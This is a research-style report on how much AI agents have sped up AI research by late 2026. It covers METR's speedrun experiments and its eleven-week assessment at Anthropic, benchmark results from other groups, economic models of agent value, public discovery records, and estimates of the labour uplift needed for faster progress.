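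The study also compares people working alone with agents working alone. In practice, a researcher can choose the direction and leave the tuning to an agent, and the two together may do better than either alone. METR expects this if people use agents sensibly, but it also cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which people did worse with AI help. METR thinks the best test would be an experiment comparing people with and without AI help, but that it would be hard to organise.

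Models can also distort the comparison by remembering improvements that people have already found. In earlier runs that started from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named some that people had found after that record, so METR left those runs out. In the runs from the March 2026 record, no model showed any knowledge of later improvements. The starting code already contained some changes by AI systems, which probably left less for the new agents to find.

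### Models released since July

Stronger models came out soon after the study. The Decoder points to Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance, both of which should help in a test like METR's. But as of 16 November, the research updates listed in METR's *Notes* included no repeat of the experiment with newer models.

The closest substitute is a large experiment that the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. It made 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts the number of training steps instead of seconds. The agents started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They had eight H200 chips each and no internet access. The table shows how much of the 690-step gap some of them closed:

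| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, which had the longest horizon in METR's study. Longer runs explain part of the difference, but Fable 5 was also far ahead after one day. Luck also matters, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours (8% of the gap), and Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of three or more runs.

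Prime Intellect found that almost all the models came up with similar ideas, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests before deciding and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that slowed training individually but sped it up together. Weaker models often dropped a good idea after one unlucky run or a bug in their own code.

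We can't derive a new expenditure horizon from these results because METR started its agents near the best that people had done, while Prime Intellect started them well behind it, where known techniques still help. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. That would have cost people about $3,400 at $200 per 1%, the price early in METR's contest, or over $42,000 at $2,500 per 1%. Fable 5's run used about 1,670 chip-hours, which cost about $5,000 at $3 per hour, plus the cost of the model itself. Whether the run was cheaper than people therefore depends on which human price applies.

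Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark from the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of what people had achieved in five months.

More recent models appear in Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), which was last updated in October. It gives agents four research tasks with fixed time limits. The best results were:

| Task | Start | Best agent | Reference | Listed cost of best run |
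|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.25 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 1.24 | $443 |
| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.37 | 0.82 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.85 | $294 |
| Improve the harness of an AI grader (agreement with people) | 50% | 81% (GPT-6 Sol) | 94% | $320 |
| Train a mid-sized model to answer finance questions (accuracy) | 35% | 45% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 59% | $540 |

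At METR's wage, $294 would pay a researcher for about two hours. That is too little time to write and tune a language-model training program, so agents are very good value on this task. But the reference model that Fable 5.2 beat dates from 2019, and the test conditions were different. Like the agents, researchers today could draw on seven more years of published methods.

In the finance task, agents had to train a larger model, with 35 billion parameters, and most made it worse. Of the 27 models used as agents, seven raised its score, two left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Claude Opus 4.7's run cost $2,901 and halved the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 5 had one of the few real successes. It found that the model left out a required piece of information in 84% of its early searches for documents, and wrote training examples to correct this. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found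 that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with a better prompt, which raised the score to 40%.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty argue that agents can find only some kinds of improvement, so even if an agent can make more progress than a person for $1,000, running it ten times won't produce ten times the progress. They compare research to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can't reach the upper branches. The robot soon clears the lower branches, and running it again doesn't help it reach the remaining apples.

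Let λ be the share of all possible improvements that agents can find. People can find all of them, but more slowly. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements, the share still undiscovered is

λ · exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · exp(−r_H·x_H)

The first term covers the low branches, where both are picking, and the second the high branches, where only people are.

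Suppose there are 100 possible improvements and agents can find 30 of them, so λ is 0.3. For each $1,000, let r_A be 0.5 and r_H 0.05, which means that agents search ten times as fast within their reach. The numbers of improvements found are then:

| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 19 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 28 | 22 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 39 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 63 |

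The curves cross at about $6,900, which is the agents' expenditure horizon. It would be a mistake to spend that much on agents, though, because their last few thousand dollars find almost nothing. The best plan is to switch to people as soon as the next dollar finds more when spent on them. This happens when spending on agents reaches

(1 / r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

which is about $2,700 here. With a total budget of $10,000, spending $2,700 on agents and then $7,300 on people finds 46 improvements, compared with 39 for people alone and 30 for agents alone.

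In this example, agents receive 27% of the money and make 48% of the discoveries. Cunningham concludes that, in general, a company's spending on agents is a poor guide to their value, because agents can do a lot of useful work before more of it stops being worth paying for. But the agents' share of the discoveries overstates what they add, because people would have found many of the same improvements. People alone would need about $12,300 to find 46 improvements, so the agents save $2,300. METR suggests this saving as an alternative to the horizon. The saving is closer to an agent's economic value but harder to measure.

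After the $10,000 is spent, 54 of the original 100 improvements are left. Spending another $2,700 on the same agents would find about 4 more, while spending it on people would find about 7. Suppose a new agent can reach 50 of the original 100 improvements and searches just as fast. Spending the $2,700 on that agent would find about 14. Under these assumptions, progress would jump with each new generation of agents and then return to the human pace.

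Cunningham and Shetty's examples of what agents had found by spring 2026 support this picture. Two AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time by about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow loops with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations on the chip. Muon, by contrast, cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one passage that agents can do about a week of professional work, and in another around a month. METR later measured a lower figure for Opus 4.8, a horizon of $3,300, which would pay for about three days of work (22 hours at $150 an hour).

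According to a survey of ability measures by METR (2026), new models seem both to lower the cost of results that were already possible and to reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price.

The newest agents don't seem to stop improving as suddenly as the model implies. Fable 5 closed 41% of the gap to the human record on its first day and another 41% over the following week or so. Its returns fell steeply, but it was still finding improvements. METR's newer models also kept making gains as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly the same amount. The limit on what an agent can find may be gradual, with some improvements that it finds only rarely.

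The model also leaves out several things that matter in real research. One discovery can make others possible, so human work may put new discoveries within an agent's reach. Agents also help people work faster, and a shortage of chips for experiments can slow both agents and people.

In an extended version of the model, the agents' improvements are to AI itself, so each generation raises the reach of the next. Suppose that one extra unit of reach brings two more improvements. If each improvement adds 0.6 units to the next generation's reach, the original unit leads to a gain of 1.2 units in the next generation and 1.44 in the one after, and progress sustains itself without people. If each adds only 0.4 units, the gains shrink to 0.8 and then 0.64, and the process fades out. The outcome depends on how many fairly easy improvements lie just above the agents' current reach, which nobody has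 measured.

Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents will struggle most with pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works at full scale. They expect prompts and harnesses to be easier because trying a new one takes few resources. In the Vals AI tests, however, agents matched or beat the references on the two pre-training tasks and fell well short on the harness task. But the language-model task used training runs of only 30 minutes and gave a precise score. On the harness task, agents saw only one overall result for 12 sample apps, and Vals AI reports that identical harnesses could get noticeably different scores. Quick and reliable feedback may matter more to an agent than the stage of AI development.

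## Has AI research already become faster?

Tests of agents measure one task at a time, while a company's research involves many tasks that depend on one another. To judge whether research as a whole has sped up, people look at its inputs (such as code and researchers' time), how quickly a company's models improve, and public discoveries. Inputs are the easiest to count, but a company can write far more code without getting better models any sooner. The rate at which models improve is a much more direct measure, but it can also rise because a company buys more chips or hires more people. Anyone can check a public discovery, but AI companies keep many of their improvements secret.

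### Code and staff estimates

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. That amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code as well as suggest it.

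Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI systems may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and they also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to this job for four years, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than that much of an engineer's time.

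Suppose an engineer used to write and merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800 lines written by AI, and suppose AI code is twice as long as human code for the same function. The 800 lines are then equivalent to 400 human-written lines. If 100 of those replace the engineer's old work and the other 300 are worth a tenth as much each, the day's output is worth 130 of the old lines, or 1.3 times as much as before, for eight times as much code.

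Staff estimates of their own speedup have risen quickly. The median estimate in the March 2026 poll was about four times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. They voted with emoji in informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

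METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

It isn't always clear what a respondent means by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a strict reading, in which AI help is as valuable as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. A looser reading, in which only coding gets four times faster, is easier to believe. If someone spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding, the same week's work would then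 take 25 hours, a gain of 1.6 times.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, without an independent audit, while it was preparing to go public.

### A randomised trial and its follow-up

METR distrusts self-reports partly because of a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

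The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The error in the developers' estimates may stay relevant for longer. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had actually made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake in March, their estimated fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with much better tools, but it shows roughly how far off an honest estimate can be.

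Newer data that METR (2026) described in February suggest that AI had begun to help. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, and that interval also included no effect. But many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger. By then, a trial that asked people to work without AI had become difficult to run, and METR decided to change the design.

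### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a company's actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, and their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

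Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, the compute used in each kind of training, headcounts, its own analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa explains, so it relied on the company's scores.

Access to internal records helped METR date progress correctly. A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. METR could date each model from the day most employees got access to it, which is also when it could start to help with research.

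Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only abilities on well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result.

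### The capability index

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark is a poor ruler for several years of progress, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its basic form, it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

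expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. With α = 0.1, for instance, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, one 20 points above it 88%, and one 30 points above it 95%. By then further progress barely changes the score, and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

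METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. On the chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The company would therefore have made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. METR also tried other ways of doing the analysis:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
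| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or statistical method, which together matter at least as much. The index has no natural unit, so the distance between two difficult benchmarks depends on how the analyst assumes difficulty is distributed. Recent models have made more progress if the hard benchmarks are further apart than the main analysis assumes, and less if they are closer together. Brinsa writes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, and a value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

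METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Analysing Anthropic's models alone may understate how good its earlier ones were and so exaggerate the later gains, which would favour the lower figure. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading and favour the higher figure.

Anthropic's public evidence also includes the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The company says this length now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which would be a 1.75-fold acceleration. Its own examples don't clearly show this speedup. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the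 second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they show how easily the choice of models and dates can change a trend.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration can produce the same average rate of progress over a single year. For example, a company that usually gains 15 points a year could gain 29 in one year by releasing an unusually large model worth an extra 14, then return to 15 the next year.

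Mowshowitz thinks one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress has otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models that METR included weaken this argument, because they continued to improve quickly after Mythos. Including them also raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published shortly before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.63 times as steep as before fits it quite well. So part of the 1.9 may be temporary, even if most of it lasts.

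The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection, about the cause of the speedup, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such break in trend in 2024, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. On this account, Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, only later, and coding agents had little to do with the speedup.

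This fits the public scores and casts doubt on the view that agents are responsible. If they were, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, because its researchers also have strong coding agents. According to nostalgebraist, each company has had only one doubling. But this objection doesn't rule out a contribution from agents, because later improvements to reasoning training may have depended on AI doing more of the work. It also can't take account of what METR saw inside Anthropic.

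### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, when progress first sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out one obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic simply started increasing its training compute faster.

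Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of research speed, it makes research about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the credit. Adding 80% of the increase to the original speed gives 1.8. Treating the contributions as multipliers gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7.

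Experiment compute complicates this, because it can start to grow faster even if training compute doesn't. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well, since they can now run more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

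If effective labour and effective experiment compute both triple, progress also triples, but tripling labour alone would raise it only by a factor of 1.83. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration after the extra experiment compute is counted separately.

The two estimates are partly answers to different questions. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made it useful, then neither the extra labour nor the extra compute would have existed without AI, and it makes sense to credit AI with both. But Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for predicting what would happen if a company got better AI and no more chips.

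### What Anthropic redacted

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help competitors speed up their own work. METR didn't endorse this reasoning, according to Brinsa, and said that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

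Outsiders can see the scores behind the figure of 1.9 and try other trend lines, as dprkay did, but they can't check the figure of 80% this way because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

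Still, the assessment deserves more weight than the company's own statements because METR controlled the method and the conclusions, and reported unfavourable alternatives such as 1.1 and 1.4. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not trying to confirm an existing belief.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic had described its progress more cautiously in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version of its risk report said that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from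 the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra, crossing it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

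When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The public numbers don't confirm this. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses Anthropic's fastest sustained rate. That rate may have been higher than the average, since Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If so, progress at 1.9 times the average is less than 1.9 times the rate the policy uses.

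### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) describes the findings, which Google DeepMind published in October in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on a new model. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and more organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

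A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. In an interview from 29 November, covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones, which is far from a process that runs without people.

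Kavukcuoglu and the October report can both be right. Suppose easy improvements are running out, so that without AI the pace would have fallen to 70% of its earlier level. If AI help brings it back to 100%, the index rises as steadily as before, and AI is responsible for almost a third of the progress. A steady trend is therefore evidence against acceleration, but only weak evidence that AI contributes little. Something may also have changed between the two statements, although a few weeks is a short time for a change to show up in the trend.

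OpenAI has a formal scale for this kind of help in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. It rates a model "High" for self-improvement if the model has about the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This rating is closer to a staff estimate than to METR's index because it describes how useful a model is to researchers and gives no rate of progress. A company could pass this threshold while its models kept improving at the old pace, for example because a shortage of chips held up the assistants' work.

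### Discoveries in public

If AI has made discovery faster, public records should also show it. In August 2026 METR used AI agents to collect dated records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and optimisation, and looked for changes in the rate of discovery since January. METR audited the agents' work but expected some mistakes to remain.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. In the table, the annual rate assumes that the rest of 2026 continues like the first part. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library and cURL a tool for transferring data:

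| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Many of the new finds are minor, but not all. Of cURL's 36 flaws, 22 had low severity. The other 14 were more serious and were found in less than six months, compared with two such flaws in all of 2025. In one database, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%. This could still change, because attackers may need months to exploit a flaw.

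Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August, though METR found the change hard to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 preprints in combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January, but not every preprint contains a discovery. Solutions to well-known open problems are a stricter measure. Ben Green's list has 100 problems in number theory and related fields. Just under two of them were solved each year from 2019 to 2025, and AI solved one and a half more in 2026. AI also helped settle one of the 18 problems that Stephen Smale posed in 1998 for the next century. Several other lists had too few solutions to show any trend.

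Two Millennium Prize problems were solved within eleven weeks this autumn, which has removed most of the doubt. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them, and this August. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities behind the proof checker Lean, certified it as correct the next day.

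METR's third group contained seven records of optimisation:

- the time to train a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun
- the time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures
- the compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
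- the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish
- the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows as the matrices get larger

None of the series showed a clear acceleration by August. On CIFAR-10, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which isn't unusually large compared with earlier records. AI made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a small share of the total. A language model received credit for only one change to Stockfish, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

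Some of these series could hardly have shown an acceleration in so short a time. Gurobi's speed rose by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases. Even if AI doubled the average gain to about 18% in the next release, that would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which could easily happen by chance. Stockfish's steady rise is better evidence because each version is tested over thousands of games.

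### A new exponent and the cost of training

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications, an exponent of 3. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.371339, but the six improvements since 2010 had together taken off only 0.0024. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, a drop of 0.12, or about 50 times as much as those six improvements combined. OpenAI published the faster method in October and a proof that no method can do better on 24 November.

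Training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices, but a lower exponent doesn't necessarily make training faster. The exponent describes only how the work grows with the matrix size n, and leaves out a constant factor. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, so if each step of the new method takes 1,000 times as long as a step of the ordinary one, the two methods are equally fast. The earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 have such large constants that nobody uses them in practice.

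AI chips are a further obstacle because their circuits are built for the ordinary method. They also often spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them, and faster methods tend to move more data and accumulate more rounding error. Although Strassen's 1969 method has an exponent of about 2.81 and a small constant, developers still mostly train with ordinary multiplication. The new exponent may lead to practical methods later, but it doesn't by itself reduce the cost of training.

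Other results from the autumn are even further from practice. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies an Anthropic model's proof of a faster way to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The number of steps grows as the number of points to the power 2.9995, instead of 3. For a network of a million points, this would save less than 1% of the steps, even if the constant factors were equal. The result is important because many computer scientists had assumed no such improvement was possible.

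The improvements that make AI more efficient are much less famous. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time came from choosing better tile sizes, which required no new mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored the training of a small helper model that drafts text for a larger one to check, and that the resulting improvements made text generation over 15% more efficient. Such gains count towards faster AI progress even though they don't solve recognized open problems.

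### Why the evidence disagrees

Secrecy explains some of the gap between METR's assessment of Anthropic and the flat public records. Companies rarely publish methods that make training cheaper, and Anthropic's redactions show how carefully it protects such information. Anthropic also limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 will help with frontier AI research, so outsiders working on the NanoGPT speedrun may have less effective help than Anthropic's staff. However, secrecy doesn't explain why Google DeepMind found no acceleration in its own internal data.

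The companies may really differ. Anthropic may have handed over more of its research to AI, or its agents may be better at this kind of work. The available figures don't allow a direct comparison, because Google DeepMind's 88% refers to code changes that need human help, while Anthropic's 26% is the reported share of all its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision. Anthropic also started from a slower period and may have been catching up with methods that others already used. Catching up would produce acceleration at Anthropic and a steady trend elsewhere, even without any help from AI.

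Each company also uses its own index. Changing the statistical assumptions moves Anthropic's result from 1.1 to 2.9, so two laboratories with identical progress could report different trends. An outside group could test this by calculating both companies' progress with the same benchmarks and assumptions, dating each model by its first internal use. So far, METR has published an assessment this detailed for only one company.

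Spending has risen along with AI's abilities, so their effects on the pace of research are hard to separate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips and staff. In public research, funding has varied by problem. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing security flaws, but nobody has offered a comparable amount for improving a chess program. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use perhaps 10,000 times as much compute on their own models as outside users do.

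The effect of extra effort may depend most on the kind of task. A security flaw is easy to confirm, and an enormous amount of code has never been checked carefully. Finding a flaw in one program doesn't make it harder to find one in another. With a record such as the strength of the chess program Stockfish, everyone improves the same program, so each gain leaves fewer for later. Ten times as much effort might find ten times as many flaws, but it would probably produce much less than ten times the improvement in Stockfish. Counting solutions to old problems, as METR did for mathematics, is more like counting flaws.

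Training a better language model involves both kinds of work. Engineers fix many separate faults, and faster repairs let the whole company move on sooner. But they also try to improve a training method that thousands of people have already worked on. METR's optimisation records are closest to this second kind of work, and they show little sign of acceleration outside the laboratories.

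## How much would faster discovery speed up AI progress as a whole?

AI models improve because companies find compute multipliers and train on more chips. Research agents directly speed up only the search for multipliers. To double the pace of AI progress without extra chips, companies would have to find multipliers more than twice as fast, and researchers would need an even larger boost.

### From twice the progress to nine times the labour

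Suppose training compute and the combined multiplier each grow fourfold in a year. Both double twice, so effective compute, which is their product, doubles four times and grows 16-fold.

Twice that pace would be eight doublings a year. If hardware still supplies two, multipliers must supply six instead of two, so they must arrive three times as fast. Over the year, they would cut the training compute needed for a given result by a factor of 64 instead of 4.

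The factor of three holds if hardware and multipliers each supply half of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. They also cite estimates for multipliers, including 3-fold a year for pre-training alone and 10-fold for the whole process of building a model. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, multipliers would have to arrive 3.4 times as fast under the 3-fold estimate and 2.7 times as fast under the 10-fold estimate.

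A much larger yearly efficiency gain can mean only a fairly modest speedup. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball starts from a company whose methods become four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise that yearly gain by 20%, double it or, though he thinks this unlikely, multiply it by ten. The tenfold case would make the yearly gain 40-fold, which is about 5.3 doublings, compared with two for a fourfold gain. Efficiency would therefore double about 2.7 times as often. If hardware supplies the other half of progress, even this extreme case would make overall progress slightly less than twice as fast.

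Finding multipliers takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. A simple model gives them equal importance:

research output = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With the same experiment compute, tripling research output takes nine times as much labour if output grows with the square root of labour. With the exponents Tadepalli uses, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, it takes about 7.4 times as much. Those exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

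### Cotra's estimate of ten times

Cotra worked through this chain on 6 November, the day after METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra assumes that multipliers now arrive two to three times as fast, which would require labour to be four to nine times as productive.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Companies normally make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress speeds up, the easy improvements run out sooner, but the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary labour uplift would be perhaps ten times after several months, but calls the figure very uncertain.

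This last step could matter much more than one would think from Cotra's round number. Suppose that research effort and multipliers both normally triple each year, so that each tripling of efficiency takes three times as much research as the one before. If multipliers begin to arrive twice as fast, the required labour uplift is 4 at first and 12 after six months. If they arrive three times as fast, it rises from 9 to 81 over the same six months. An estimate of ten is therefore close to the case where multipliers arrive twice as fast.

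A tenfold uplift in this sense would help more than having ten times as many staff, because the larger staff would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, 12 times, in informal polls, which are weak evidence.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that uplifts of this size are implausible because they imply that AI is too valuable. With Greenblatt's exponents, a company whose researchers work seven times as fast with AI would rather lose either 91% of its experiment compute or 98% of its researchers than give up its AI models.

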